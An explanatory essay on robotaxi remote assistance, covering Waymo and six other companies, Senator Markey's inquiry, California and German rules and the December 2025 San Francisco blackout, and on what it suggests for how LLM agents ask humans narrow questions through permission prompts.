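# What robotaxi remote assistance teaches about AI agents asking humans narrow questions

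## Remote assistance, remote driving and AI agents that ask

A robotaxi is a taxi that carries paying passengers with nobody behind the wheel. Its software handles most streets unaided, but it can also send a question to a person in an operations centre. *Fleet response*, published by the robotaxi company Waymo in 2024, describes a car approaching a construction site where traffic cones are set out in an odd pattern. The software cannot tell which lane the cones are meant to close, so it sends the question to the operations centre. A person there looks at live video from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional drawing of what the sensors have detected, rewinds the video if necessary, and indicates the closed lane, without steering or braking the car. The software weighs the answer together with any new sensor data, and the car drives on.

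This is a narrow question because it has only a few permitted answers, fixed in advance, such as one of four lanes, or yes or no. People who use AI agents for programming or office work also answer narrow questions, usually about whether the agent may run a certain command. The vocabulary for robotaxis is more settled than the vocabulary for AI agents because standards bodies and regulators have written it down.

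### Who is driving

An automated driving system is the onboard hardware and software that steers, brakes and decides without a human driver. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering association's standard known as J3016, is the usual reference for such terms. It sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full). Much of it depends on the concept of the dynamic driving task, which covers everything a driver does from moment to moment, including steering, braking, watching the road and planning the next manoeuvre, but not choosing the destination or waypoints. A level 3 system can rely on a human who is ready to take over, while a level 4 system, such as Waymo's, has to reach safety on its own.

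The safe state it tries to reach is called the minimal risk condition. *Express Terms*, the January 2026 draft of California's rules for driverless vehicles, defines this as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The draft comes from the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits. California's older wording used the looser term "low-risk operating condition". Some risk remains under either definition, because a stopped car may be blocking a bus or a fire engine.

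Remote help can get a stopped car moving again or prevent the stop. J3016 defines remote assistance as information or advice that a person elsewhere provides when the automated driving system meets a situation it cannot manage, so that the trip can continue. The system performs the whole driving task throughout. In remote driving, a person elsewhere performs some or all of that task in real time by steering, braking or accelerating.

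SAE's magazine, Autonomous Vehicle Engineering (2021), illustrates the difference with a car that cannot complete a passing manoeuvre by itself and signals the operations centre. In remote driving, someone there performs the pass using a joystick wirelessly linked to the steering and brakes. In remote assistance, that person sends instructions and the car carries out the pass itself. The magazine classes the car as level 3 in the first case and level 4 in the second.

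The two arrangements also differ in whether the human or the system has final authority. The British standards body BSI (2023) records an earlier definition, adapted from J3016, under which a remote driver has authority to overrule the automated driving system. In remote assistance, the system can reject the human's advice. The onboard check is the test by which the system accepts, delays or refuses an answer before acting. The best practice published by an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2023), uses the same division of authority. It limits the human to guidance, suggestions or recommendations, "without direct control of the vehicle", and calls the conditions in which a vehicle can request them "triggers".

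### California's rules of April 2026

On 28 April 2026, California adopted rules that give the distinction between remote driving and remote assistance legal force. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) summarizes the two roles. A remote driver is a person outside the driver's seat who performs part or all of the driving task in real time. A remote assistant is a person outside the driver's seat who can give the vehicle information or advice when it meets a situation it cannot manage. The assistant can also revise the vehicle's goals or tasks and alert the system that it needs to fall back to a minimal risk condition. The rules expressly exclude remote driving from the assistant's role.

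Remote assistants and remote drivers both need a valid driving licence. The DMV has confirmed to the committee that a foreign licence counts, which allows companies to staff these jobs from abroad. Remote drivers must also have held a licence for three years, have no negligent-operator points on it, and hold the right class of licence for the vehicle. A company that uses remote drivers must tell the DMV which driving tasks it may assign to them and in what circumstances. A company that uses remote assistants must tell the DMV who they are, and must train and certify them.

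Remote assistants in California may not drive the vehicle, but they must be able to immobilise it and bring it to a controlled stop. This duty is slightly at odds with the idea that they only give advice.

The distinction between remote assistance and remote driving is also less clear in practice than in its definition. Planning a manoeuvre is part of the driving task, yet Waymo lets its assistants propose a path in the most complex cases. Waymo argues that the system evaluates the proposal and stays in control of the car. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026), in letters to the industry, objected that the difference between operating a vehicle and issuing specific directives to its software "can be difficult to discern". Both have a point, because a proposal is close to a slow steering command if the system follows practically every path it receives, but is truly advice if the system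 often declines. Settling the question would require figures on how often human input changes what a car does, which the companies have not released.

### How the arrangement became public

In its 2024 explanation, Waymo openly described its use of remote assistance, which it compared to phoning a friend, but did not say how many people answered, where they worked or how often the cars sent requests. Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked for those facts on 3 February 2026 in letters to seven companies: Aurora (which runs driverless trucks), May Mobility, Motional, Nuro, Tesla, Waymo and Zoox. The 14 questions in each letter covered the remote staff's powers, locations, licences and sobriety, connection delays, cybersecurity, and any crash or near miss in which remote help had played a part.

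A day later Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, testified at the Senate Commerce Committee's *Hit the Road, Mac* (2026) hearing. His *Written Testimony* (Peña, 2026) covered the company's safety record and internal governance at length but did not mention remote assistance. When Markey raised it, Peña disclosed that some of Waymo's remote assistants worked overseas (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Two weeks later, Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reported that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The company's letter to Markey added that roughly half of them were in the Philippines.

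The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published *Remote Back Seat Operators* on 31 March 2026. Its first finding was that every company had refused to disclose how often its staff step in. Markey's letters had asked for the number of sessions per mile or per trip, and for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's driving plan. Markey is a critic of the industry and was preparing legislation, so the finding is worth checking against the companies' replies, which his office published in full.

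The claim that the companies refused to say how often their vehicles request remote help holds up, though they declined in different ways. *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) says only that the frequency "varies". May Mobility answered that its rate was continually changing, that numbers from different companies were not comparable, and that the figure was confidential. Waymo treated the figure as a trade secret but said that requests per mile had fallen materially over time. Tesla skipped the question, going from 1(b) to 1(d). Nuro and Zoox replied in general terms without giving a frequency. Motional came closest, saying that unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and account for about 6% now, but those shares don't show how many interactions there were. "Refused" may be a strong word for a company that left the question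 out, but the senator's office also sent follow-up inquiries and still had no number to publish.

The argument about comparability has some merit. Waymo says that requests range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle, and that the system resolves the vast majority of them before a human answers. A single total would lump all of these together, but that is a reason to publish the count by type rather than withhold it.

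Markey's letter to Waymo contains an older example of how hard such counts can be to interpret. A former remote operator reportedly told Reuters in 2021 that they had to "disengage" the driving system and intervene around 30 times a day. Waymo had publicly reported 21 disengagements for all of 2020, over more than 600,000 miles. The letter says the reason for the discrepancy is unclear. Different definitions may explain part of it. Under California's definition, a disengagement meant switching the automated mode off, so a car that received advice with the system still running had not disengaged.

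California has now dropped disengagement reports. Companies must instead report immobilisations, hard braking, system failures and miles travelled, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. An immobilisation is a stop in an active traffic lane that ends only when someone retrieves the vehicle or a human drives it, in person or remotely. A car that waits in the lane for advice and then continues by itself does not count, so the new reports will not show how often cars ask for advice either.

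The senator's remaining findings concern overseas staff, licences, connection delays and the companies' assurance that their systems ignore bad advice. The senator doubts that assurance because of a Waymo car that passed a school bus. Of the seven companies, only Tesla said its staff may take direct control of a vehicle, at low speed and as a last resort.

### Agents built on language models

A large language model (LLM) is a program, trained on a large amount of text, that produces text in response to text. It cannot open a file or send an email on its own. An LLM agent is an LLM that carries out tasks by calling software tools over many steps. The ordinary software that runs those calls is called the harness.

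Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a bug in a website. The harness passes the request to the model with a list of tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as which file to read. The harness runs the call and adds the result to the text the model works from. The model then makes another call, and the loop continues until it writes a final reply. A long job can take hundreds of rounds, and nobody watches most of them.

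A single call can do damage, for example by deleting a folder, publishing unfinished work or spending money. Before running such a call, the harness can show the user a permission prompt, which displays the proposed action and asks the user to allow or refuse it. A rule in the harness typically triggers the prompt, whether or not the model's output suggested doubt. If the user allows the call, it generally runs as it stands, whereas a robotaxi's onboard check comes after the human's answer.

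The question about the cones more closely resembles a clarifying question, which the model itself writes when a request is ambiguous. For example, a user asks the model to send an invoice to Martin, but the address book has two Martins. The user can answer in their own words, or choose from a short list if the harness offers one.

AI agents send permission prompts and clarifying questions through an escalation channel, the whole process by which an agent asks a human something and gets an answer. The channel includes the condition that triggers the question, the screen that displays it, and what happens if nobody replies. The answerer, the human who responds, is usually the person who gave the agent its task and wants it finished. Robotaxi companies instead use trained staff who don't need the ride themselves.

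### A fast machine and a badly placed human

In both settings, a machine that acts quickly needs a judgement from someone who is poorly placed to give it. A remote assistant sees a good deal through the cameras and sensors, but less than a person at the kerb would. The user of an LLM agent may see one command and none of the forty steps that led to it.

The answer also arrives late. Waymo's letter says the average time between a request and the advice is "a matter of seconds". During those seconds the automated driving system keeps making decisions and traffic keeps moving, so the answer may no longer fit the situation on the street. An AI agent's user may take an hour to answer. That delay usually does less harm because a halted program blocks no traffic, though the files and web pages it was working on can also change while it waits.

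The person answering a request is also likely to have others waiting. Waymo's figures imply about 43 vehicles for each assistant on duty, and the assistants take requests from a shared pool, moving to the next car as soon as they finish with the last. A programmer running several agents at once is in a similar position, but without the training or the shift schedule.

A person with little time and a partial view relies heavily on how the machine frames the question, which includes its wording, options, default answer and accompanying evidence. For example, someone can answer yes to "Do the cones close the right-hand lane?" after glancing at one lane, while "Which lane do the cones close?" may make them check the others. Repetition can also lead to rubber-stamping, or approval by habit. Someone who has allowed forty harmless commands in a morning may allow the forty-first without reading it.

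## When the car asks and what the human may answer

### The decision to ask

A remote assistant usually learns of a problem only because a car has sent a request. Waymo's assistants do not watch particular cars, and Tesla's operators cannot connect to a vehicle at will, according to the company's letter to Markey. The onboard software therefore largely controls what people in the operations centre see. If it misreads a street without detecting any uncertainty, it does not send a request.

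The companies differ in when their cars request help. Motional's cars typically come to a safe stop when they meet something ambiguous and then request help. May Mobility's vehicles request it when a manoeuvre would take them outside their pre-approved driving behaviour. Waymo's cars request help more freely. Waymo told Markey in a letter that its automated driving system (ADS) contacts an assistant when extra context may help, "even if the ADS can confidently proceed". The system resolves the vast majority of these requests itself before an answer arrives.

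It may seem odd to ask a question that the car could do without, but a short calculation shows when it makes sense. Suppose the system has a best guess about which lane some cones close. Let p be the probability that the guess is wrong, and L the loss from acting on a wrong guess, in minutes of delay or any other convenient unit. If the car acts alone, its expected loss is pL. If it asks and follows the answer, the error probability becomes the answerer's, e, and the car also pays D, the cost of the delay. Its expected loss is then eL + D. Asking is better when pL is larger than eL + D, which rearranges to:

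(p − e)L > D

Suppose that driving into the closed lane would delay the car by 60 minutes, because someone would have to come and retrieve it. The assistant is wrong 2% of the time, and asking takes half a minute. If the car's guess has a 10% chance of being wrong, asking saves (0.10 − 0.02) × 60 = 4.8 minutes on average, so the car should ask. If the guess has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, asking saves only 18 seconds on average, which is less than the time it takes to ask, so the car should drive on. The break-even chance of a wrong guess is p = e + D/L, or about 2.8% here, where e is the assistant's error rate, D is the time it takes to ask, and L is the time lost if the car drives into the closed lane.

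If the human errs as often as the car, p − e is zero and asking doesn't help, however serious a mistake would be. Both error rates have to be measured on the cases that trigger requests, because an assistant who reads 99% of ordinary street scenes correctly may do much worse on scenes the software can't handle. None of the seven companies gave Markey either rate.

The formula assumes that the car follows whatever answer it gets, so it doesn't apply when the car treats the answer as a second opinion. Suppose the car and the assistant are each wrong 10% of the time on a yes-or-no question, and their errors are independent. They agree 82% of the time, and when they agree, they are wrong only about 1.2% of the time. When they disagree, the car can stop or take another street. So an assistant who is no more accurate than the car can still help, provided the car has a safe third option. Their errors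 are probably not independent, though, because the assistant sees the same confusing cones through the car's own cameras.

L depends on what the car would do without an answer. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the cones close the right-hand lane. The car loses 60 minutes if it enters a closed lane and one minute if it avoids an open one. If it keeps out of the lane, it will be wrong 70% of the time but lose only a minute each time, so even a perfect answer would save no more than 42 seconds on average. A cautious default can make a question unnecessary even when the system is very unsure.

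The rule may also explain why Waymo's cars ask early. A car doing 30 mph that detects the cones from 150 metres away has about 11 seconds before it reaches them. If the answer takes eight seconds, the passenger loses no time. With D close to zero, the car should ask whenever the assistant is even slightly more likely than the car to be right, which can include cases where the system is fairly confident. A car that stops before asking, as Motional's typically do, loses time to the stop and the whole wait, but it doesn't risk entering the wrong lane while it waits.

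Early questions take little of the passenger's time but still take up an assistant's attention, which other cars may need. When a car stops to wait, D should also include the time lost by everyone stuck behind it. A company that counts only its own passenger's time will set D too low, and its cars will ask too often.

Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is not material to understanding how its system performs, partly because the system resolves most of them itself. This is partly right, but a request can lapse either because the software reached the right conclusion or because it became confident in a wrong one. Waymo could tell these apart by having assistants answer a random sample of lapsed requests anyway and comparing their answers with what the cars did. This would give a rough estimate of p, which would be more informative than the count Markey asked for.

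All of this depends on the system's estimate of its own error rate. If the software estimates p at 1% when the true figure is 20%, the car does not ask, and the request logs contain no record of the missed question. A company can find such cases only by reviewing crashes, complaints and recorded drives.

### The range of permitted answers

The assistant's options depend on the type of request the car makes. They range from stating a single fact to driving the car, which Tesla allows.

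The narrowest requests are for facts. Waymo's assistants check whether a car is empty or clean, and they confirm whether a collision has happened. Waymo designed the collision alert to reach them in about a tenth of a second, but the car pulls over whether or not they confirm the collision.

The assistant has slightly more say in questions about lanes. Waymo explained in 2024 that an assistant can mark a lane as closed or request that the car use a particular lane. The software still chooses among the remaining lanes after a closure, but a request makes that choice for it unless the onboard check intervenes.

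An assistant can also approve a plan the car has already made. In an example from Motional's letter, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, stops, and sends its plan with some context. The assistant can approve the plan or suggest another, such as making two lane changes in a row to get through a blocked area instead of waiting for it to clear.

Proposing a path is more work because the assistant has to come up with the plan. In Waymo's example, a truck needs to get past on a blocked, narrow street. Waymo's cars don't usually drive on private driveways, so an assistant guides the car onto one to make room for the truck.

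Some commands trigger a movement directly. If a Waymo car has stopped in the lane next to the shoulder of a fast road, specially trained staff can use a tool to prompt it to move forward a short distance at 2 mph, at fixed steering angles, until it is fully on the shoulder. As of February 2026, Waymo had never used the tool outside training. Tesla's operators can similarly move a car a short distance forwards or backwards.

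Remote driving gives the person the most power. Tesla's operators may use it only as a last resort, to move a badly placed car without waiting for a first responder or a Tesla employee to reach it. They can take control of a car moving at no more than 2 mph and then drive it at up to 10 mph. Elsewhere in the same letter, however, Tesla says direct control starts only from a standstill.

The table summarizes what each company told Markey in February and March 2026.

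| Company | When a vehicle asks | What the person may answer | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | In certain scenarios, such as an unusual road closure | Information or advice | No |
| May Mobility | When a driving choice falls outside pre-approved behaviour | Approve the vehicle's proposal or suggest a choice | No |
| Motional | In ambiguous or novel situations, usually after stopping or at very low speed | Approve the vehicle's plan, suggest another path, or direct it to move or stop | No |
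| Nuro | In uncertain or unusual situations | "Limited, structured input" | No |
| Tesla | When the system or a rider requests help | Advice, a new path or waypoint, a short nudge | Yes, as a last resort, up to 10 mph |
| Waymo | When more context may help, even if the car could proceed | Facts, lane closures, a lane, a proposed path; a fixed 2 mph movement, unused outside training | No |
| Zoox | When the system needs additional input | An assessment of the scene or a suggested path | No |

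These are the companies' own descriptions, and some are much vaguer than others. Aurora's "information or advice" and Nuro's "structured input" could mean anything from reporting a closed lane to drawing a path. Nuro withheld details partly on security grounds, and Interiano, writing for Aurora, offered Senator Edward J. Markey's staff a private briefing. Motional's answers come from an easier setting because, as Markey's office noted, its vehicles typically operated with a human supervisor present.

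Waymo's "no" in the last column is debatable. A person who makes a car creep forward at a fixed steering angle is certainly doing more than giving advice, though they aren't driving in the ordinary sense. The risk is limited because the tool has a low speed and short range, and because Waymo hasn't needed it.

### Approving manoeuvres under German law

At May Mobility and Motional, the vehicle often makes a proposal and a person judges it. German law nearly requires this arrangement. Since 2021, driverless vehicles in Germany have needed a "technical supervisor", a person who can deactivate the vehicle or enable manoeuvres from outside (Library of Congress, 2021). The supervisor does not replace the driver and need not watch the vehicle constantly. The system must alert the supervisor when a manoeuvre needs approval, according to the Federal Ministry for Digital and Transport's *German and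 European Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2024).

The German government's bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), sets out the sequence. If a car could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must first put itself into a minimal risk condition. It must then propose manoeuvres and supply the data the supervisor needs to judge them. The supervisor decides whether to approve a manoeuvre, and the car carries it out by itself. The bill's explanatory notes give examples such as passing a crashed car on the wrong side of the road and driving through a traffic light stuck on red.

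German law prescribes approval of the car's own proposal, at least where the obstacle is a traffic rule. For other difficulties, it is enough that the supervisor can specify a manoeuvre for the car to carry out. The car must check any such manoeuvre and refuse it if it would endanger people. The explanatory notes place more emphasis on approval than the law's text does. Under the notes, the car is expected to propose at least one manoeuvre, with the supervisor's own suggestions added where possible.

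Both texts exclude split-second problems from remote assistance. The bill requires the car to signal its need for a manoeuvre with enough time to spare, and according to the notes, the car must handle sudden disturbances in driving by itself. Waymo writes in its letter that its requests are not meant to help avoid collisions in real time.

Parliament made one important change to the supervisor's duty. The government's wording required the supervisor to release a manoeuvre as soon as the car displayed it and the data allowed an assessment. Taken literally, this obliged the supervisor to approve any proposal they could assess, so consulting them would have added only delay. The transport committee's version, in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Verkehr und digitale Infrastruktur* (2021), requires the supervisor to evaluate the manoeuvre and release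 it only if it does not endanger road safety.

*Autonomes Fahren* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2026), from the German parliament's research service, records that the same technical duties were still in force in May 2026. Remote driving has had its own ordinance since 2025. Under the transport ministry's operating rules, the *Autonome-Fahrzeuge-Genehmigungs-und-Betriebs-Verordnung* (Bundesministerium für Digitales und Verkehr, 2022), a company seeking permission to operate in an area must also prove that it can release manoeuvres there at all times.

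A German approval often supplies authority more than information. The software may have correctly worked out that the light is stuck and the junction is clear, but it lacks the authority to cross on red. Under the ask-or-act rule, a car with a very low p would go ahead, whereas the law requires it to ask regardless. This makes a named person responsible for judging that the general rule should give way in this case. According to the Wissenschaftliche Dienste, that person is liable for negligence under ordinary tort law. Permission prompts for LLM agents work on a similar principle, since they can appear even when the model's output shows no doubt.

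German law also deals with the question the American companies would not answer. Under the Bundesregierung's bill, a vehicle's keeper (usually the operating company) must store the number and times of released manoeuvres and the commands sent to the vehicle from outside. The federal motor transport authority can demand these records when it needs them for its work. The bill doesn't make the figures public, but it at least lets a regulator see how often cars ask for this kind of approval.

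### How much information an answer carries

A car sends a remote assistant far more data than the assistant sends back. Waymo's cars send live video from several cameras and a three-dimensional scene. Zoox's staff can also see what the system is planning to do next. If four cameras each send 2 million bits a second, a modest rate for compressed video, an assistant who watches for ten seconds receives 80 million bits and may reply with a single word.

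Information theory measures the reply by its entropy, which is the average amount of information it carries, given how likely each answer was beforehand. If the possible answers have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy in bits is:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

A yes-or-no answer at even odds carries 1 bit. If 97% of the answers are yes, the average falls to about 0.19 bits. More than three-quarters of that comes from the rare refusals. A "yes" that everyone expected carries only 0.04 bits, while a "no" carries about 5. (The 97% is an assumption, as none of the seven companies has published its approval rate.)

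An answer that picks one of four equally likely lanes carries 2 bits of information. If the car already gives one lane an 85% chance and the other three 5% each, the answer carries about 0.85 bits on average.

A drawn path carries more information. If the assistant places ten points along the road ahead, each in one of 64 positions from side to side, every point takes 6 bits and the path carries at most 60. But a car can't jump sideways, and if each point after the first has only eight plausible positions, the total falls to 33 bits. Remote driving at ten commands a second, each with one of 64 steering positions and one of 16 speeds, would take at most 100 bits a second, or 3,000 bits for half a minute. The actual amount would be lower because each command resembles the one before it.

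The entropy of the answers is only an upper limit on what the car can learn from them about the street. Someone who rejected 3% of plans at random would also produce answers with an entropy of 0.19 bits, and the car would learn nothing from them. If 3% of the car's plans are bad, and the assistant rejects 80% of the bad plans and 1% of the good ones, each answer carries about 0.11 bits about whether the plan is good.

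A small amount of information can still be very valuable. If 3% of plans are bad and the assistant always judges them correctly, the car should ask under the ask-or-act rule when 0.03L is greater than D, which means a bad plan must do more than 33 times as much harm as the delay. A blocked lane might meet that threshold and a collision easily would, but an awkward parking spot probably wouldn't. If the assistant says yes to everything, e rises to 3% as well and asking has no benefit.

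The number of bits in an answer is also a poor guide to how much control it gives the human. Waymo's 2 mph tool needs little more than a "go" to move the car, whereas a proposed path contains dozens of bits and the car can reject it. Designers of such a channel have to limit the content of answers and their authority separately.

### What narrow answers make possible

Narrow answers tend to stay true for longer. "The cones close the right-hand lane" will probably still be true in a minute, but a steering command is outdated in a fraction of a second. Waymo told Markey that it has never used remote driving because remote driving is far more sensitive to network delay than advice about context is. Zoox made a similar argument in its letter and added that its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with current conditions.

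Fixed answers also let a company test people on one type of request at a time. Waymo passes a request only to an assistant with a certificate for that type, and the assistant's account opens only the tools that the certificate covers. Trainees practise on playbacks of real events and must pass a test before they handle live requests. Waymo then scores assistants on correctness and handling time. Those who make a mistake lose their certification until they retrain.

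This kind of scoring works because a narrow question, such as which lane the cones closed, usually has a right answer that a reviewer can check afterwards. Half a minute of remote driving is harder to score because the reviewer would have to judge hundreds of small corrections, most of which could reasonably have been different.

A narrow channel also limits the damage an intruder can do. Someone who broke into the connection to an Aurora truck could send false advice but could not steer or brake, because Aurora designed the truck without remote control of either. Tesla has to protect a more powerful channel. Its operators log in with a hardware security device, and the car limits speed and acceleration and checks the connection quality before accepting commands.

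Even with this protection, false answers sent to hundreds of cars at once could stop them in traffic or misdirect them around road closures. A system that checks for immediate hazards would not necessarily catch a false answer about which street is open. The attack would be harder if the channel accepted answers only to open requests, because each car would first have to ask a suitable question.

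### What a fixed list leaves out

The main drawback of narrow questions is that the assistant may know something the car didn't ask about. For example, a car might ask which of four lanes the cones close, when the assistant can see on the video that a police officer further up the road is turning all the traffic back. Each of the four answers is then either false or irrelevant, and the useful reply, "turn round", isn't an option.

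This weakness is awkward because the designers based the list on what they expected, and cars ask for help mainly when they meet something unusual. The software's doubt about the cones may be a sign that the question's assumptions don't fit the street. If so, an assistant who picks the least bad option gives the car a clear, confident answer to the wrong question. The wording can make this more likely.

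Waymo addresses part of the problem by allowing broader answers as the situation gets more complex, from a lane closure up to a complete path. Regulators have added stopping the car as an answer that is always available. California requires that remote assistants be able to bring a vehicle to a controlled stop, and German law lets the supervisor deactivate a vehicle at any time, after which it puts itself into a minimal risk condition. The assistant who sees the police officer can therefore at least stop the car, whatever question it sent. But stopping gives the system no information about what was wrong, and a stationary car may be in the officer's way.

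Adding a "none of these" option would be a simple improvement. It would raise the maximum information in an answer to a four-lane question from 2 bits to about 2.3, and choosing it would indicate that the system's description of the scene is probably wrong. The car could then pass the request to someone with more options instead of treating a forced choice as fact. The option would need some protection against overuse, since an assistant under time pressure could use it to get rid of any difficult case.

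Free-form replies would solve the problem more completely, but the driving software would have to interpret them correctly before acting. LLM agents have an advantage here because their users can reply in ordinary language. But they lose some of the benefits of narrow answers, because a paragraph of instructions is harder to check and can authorize more than its writer intended.

### When the common questions disappear

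The right list of answers also changes as the software improves. The best public evidence comes from Motional, where unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% by March 2026. The company credits better lane changing and other ways of avoiding obstacles. It also says that plans reviewed by humans can become training data, so the answers help make later questions unnecessary.

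The two percentages are consistent with very different changes in the number of interactions. Of every 100 interactions in 2022, 90 concerned obstacles and 10 concerned other things. If the other things still produce 10 interactions over the same distance, obstacles now produce fewer than one, and the total has dropped by almost 90%. If the total is still 100, obstacle interactions have dropped to 6 and the others have risen to 94. Motional's description of its progress suggests something closer to the first case, but only the underlying counts could confirm it.

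In either case, the assistants' work has changed. In 2022 they mostly saw one kind of problem, so they got plenty of practice and the designers had a good idea of which answers to offer. Motional has not broken down the other 94%, so a new category may account for most of them, but the remaining requests are probably more varied. Under the ask-or-act rule, better software pushed p for most obstacles below the break-even point, and the cars stopped asking about them. The remaining requests come from situations where p is still high. The human error rate, e, may also be higher there, because the assistants have less practice with each situation and the fixed answers are less likely to fit.

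## Waiting for the answer: latency, queues and the San Francisco blackout

A car's request for help and its video first have to reach the operations centre. An assistant then has to become free, look at the scene and reply, and the reply has to travel back to the car. On an ordinary day, looking and replying probably take the longest. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, the queue for an assistant grew so long that some cars stood still at junctions, waiting for permission to cross.

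### Network delay

Latency is the time a message takes to travel between car and assistant. Waymo puts its median one-way latency at about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. An exchange needs a message each way, so the network adds roughly 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. Waymo says the whole exchange takes a "matter of seconds". If that means eight seconds, the network accounts for about 4% of the wait for an assistant in Arizona and 6% for one in the Philippines.

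The table shows the figures that the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey collected from the seven companies' letters and follow-up messages.

| Company | Typical one-way latency | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not published | Not published |
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Motional | 300 ms from vehicle to centre, 80 ms back | Not published |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not published |
| Tesla | Not published | Not published |
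| Waymo | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | Not published |
| Zoox | Not published | 333 ms |

The numbers are hard to compare because some are medians, some are averages and May Mobility's is a range. Waymo's median doesn't show how slow the slower half of its messages were, although Markey had asked for the worst case. Motional's figures are probably lopsided because video takes far more data than a short reply.

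Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. A car at 30 mph covers about four metres in that time. A remote driver who sees the car drifting towards the kerb is watching delayed video, and the steering correction takes more time to reach the car. The driver may then correct again before seeing the effect of the first correction, and the car starts to weave.

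The same delay makes no difference when an assistant is telling a car which lane some cones close. Markey's office argues that every millisecond counts when a car suddenly needs guidance in a dangerous situation, though it acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance. That would be a good argument if cars relied on assistants to avoid collisions, but Waymo and Zoox both told Markey that theirs do not.

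The office also objects to Waymo's overseas staff, whose latency is two-thirds higher than their American colleagues'. Waymo replied that network layout matters more than distance, and that its American centres have the same latency despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. Using overseas staff adds only about 0.2 seconds to an exchange that takes several seconds. Latency matters most for Tesla, because Tesla allows remote driving, but the company published no figure. Its 10 mph limit reduces the risk, since a car at that speed covers about 1.3 metres in 300 ms.

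### Stale answers and stale questions

The seconds an assistant spends looking and replying matter more, because the street can change in the meantime. Suppose a fact about the street changes at random, on average once every T seconds. The chance that it has changed after t seconds is:

1 − e^(−t/T)

If road crews move a set of cones once an hour on average, an eight-second-old answer about them has a 0.2% chance of being out of date. If a gap in cross traffic lasts five seconds on average, an eight-second-old answer that the way is clear has an 80% chance of being out of date. (The hour and the five seconds are assumptions.)

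Some questions mix the two kinds of fact. When a Waymo car asks whether it may cross a junction with a dark traffic light, the assistant confirms that it is "safe and appropriate" to proceed. The light will probably stay dark for hours, but the junction may be clear only for a moment. The assistant is well placed to judge the light, but the car has to judge for itself whether the junction is clear when it moves off.

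Time in the queue can instead make the question irrelevant. An assistant who picks up a request after four minutes sees live video, so the answer is only as old as the time spent looking and replying. But by then the cones may be gone, or a police officer may be waving the car through. If the software immediately withdraws requests that the car has resolved by itself, the queue shrinks. Otherwise, assistants spend part of a busy evening answering questions that no longer matter.

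### What cars do when nobody answers

Most of the companies told Markey what happens when the connection fails. Motional's and Nuro's vehicles bring themselves to a safe state, and Zoox's can pull over without help. Waymo's cars look for a safe place to pull over, and Waymo instructs its staff to escalate the problem if latency becomes significant.

Even when the connection works, the operations centre may be too busy for anyone to answer. Interiano covered both cases for Aurora, writing that if a specialist does not respond "for whatever reason", the truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional wrote that if a problem cannot be resolved remotely, the vehicle stays in a minimal risk condition and the company may send staff to the scene.

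Waymo's cars had no such fallback at dark traffic lights in December 2025, or at least did not use it soon enough. In a January filing with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) said that the cars "wait until their requests are addressed". This rule is cautious as long as answers come quickly, but when they don't, each car stays where it stopped, which may be in a traffic lane. A time limit would force the designers to decide what the car should do if no answer has come, and LLM agents need one for the same reason.

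In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith suggests that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, is arguably level 3 rather than level 4. Smith wants the engineering standard J3016 to set a minimum for what counts as a minimal risk condition. This would close a gap, because a company can currently describe a stop in the middle of a junction as the safe outcome.

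### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A fire at a PG&E substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Some traffic lights were dark by noon. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area.

Waymo's software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns crossing. In some cases the car also asks a remote assistant to confirm that it should go. This worked without notable trouble for the first few hours of the blackout. At about 3 pm Waymo began calling some cars back, but only because its own facilities had lost power.

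At about 5 pm, confirmation requests rose well above their usual level, and answers took longer. Some cars waited at the junctions for an answer, which added to the traffic jams. At about 5:55 pm, Waymo suspended the service and worked to park its cars or bring them back to the depot. It resumed service the next day, except where the power was still out.

The filing lists 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in the affected area, using the commission's definition of a stop in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In over 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. The rest ended with staff or first responders retrieving the car, which in some cases had parked out of the way. The SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, counts at least 63 retrievals, which fits Waymo's percentage. The SFCTA's statement that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled is wrong because it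 treats stops as cars. The 829 cars averaged just under two stops each.

Waymo cautions that not all of the stops involved dark traffic lights. Some cars were stuck in ordinary congestion, behind another stationary vehicle or among erratic drivers. The company adds that without an expert review of each stop, it cannot always tell whether the car needed help. The number of stops caused by slow confirmations is therefore lower than 1,593, perhaps much lower, but the count leaves out every wait of under two minutes.

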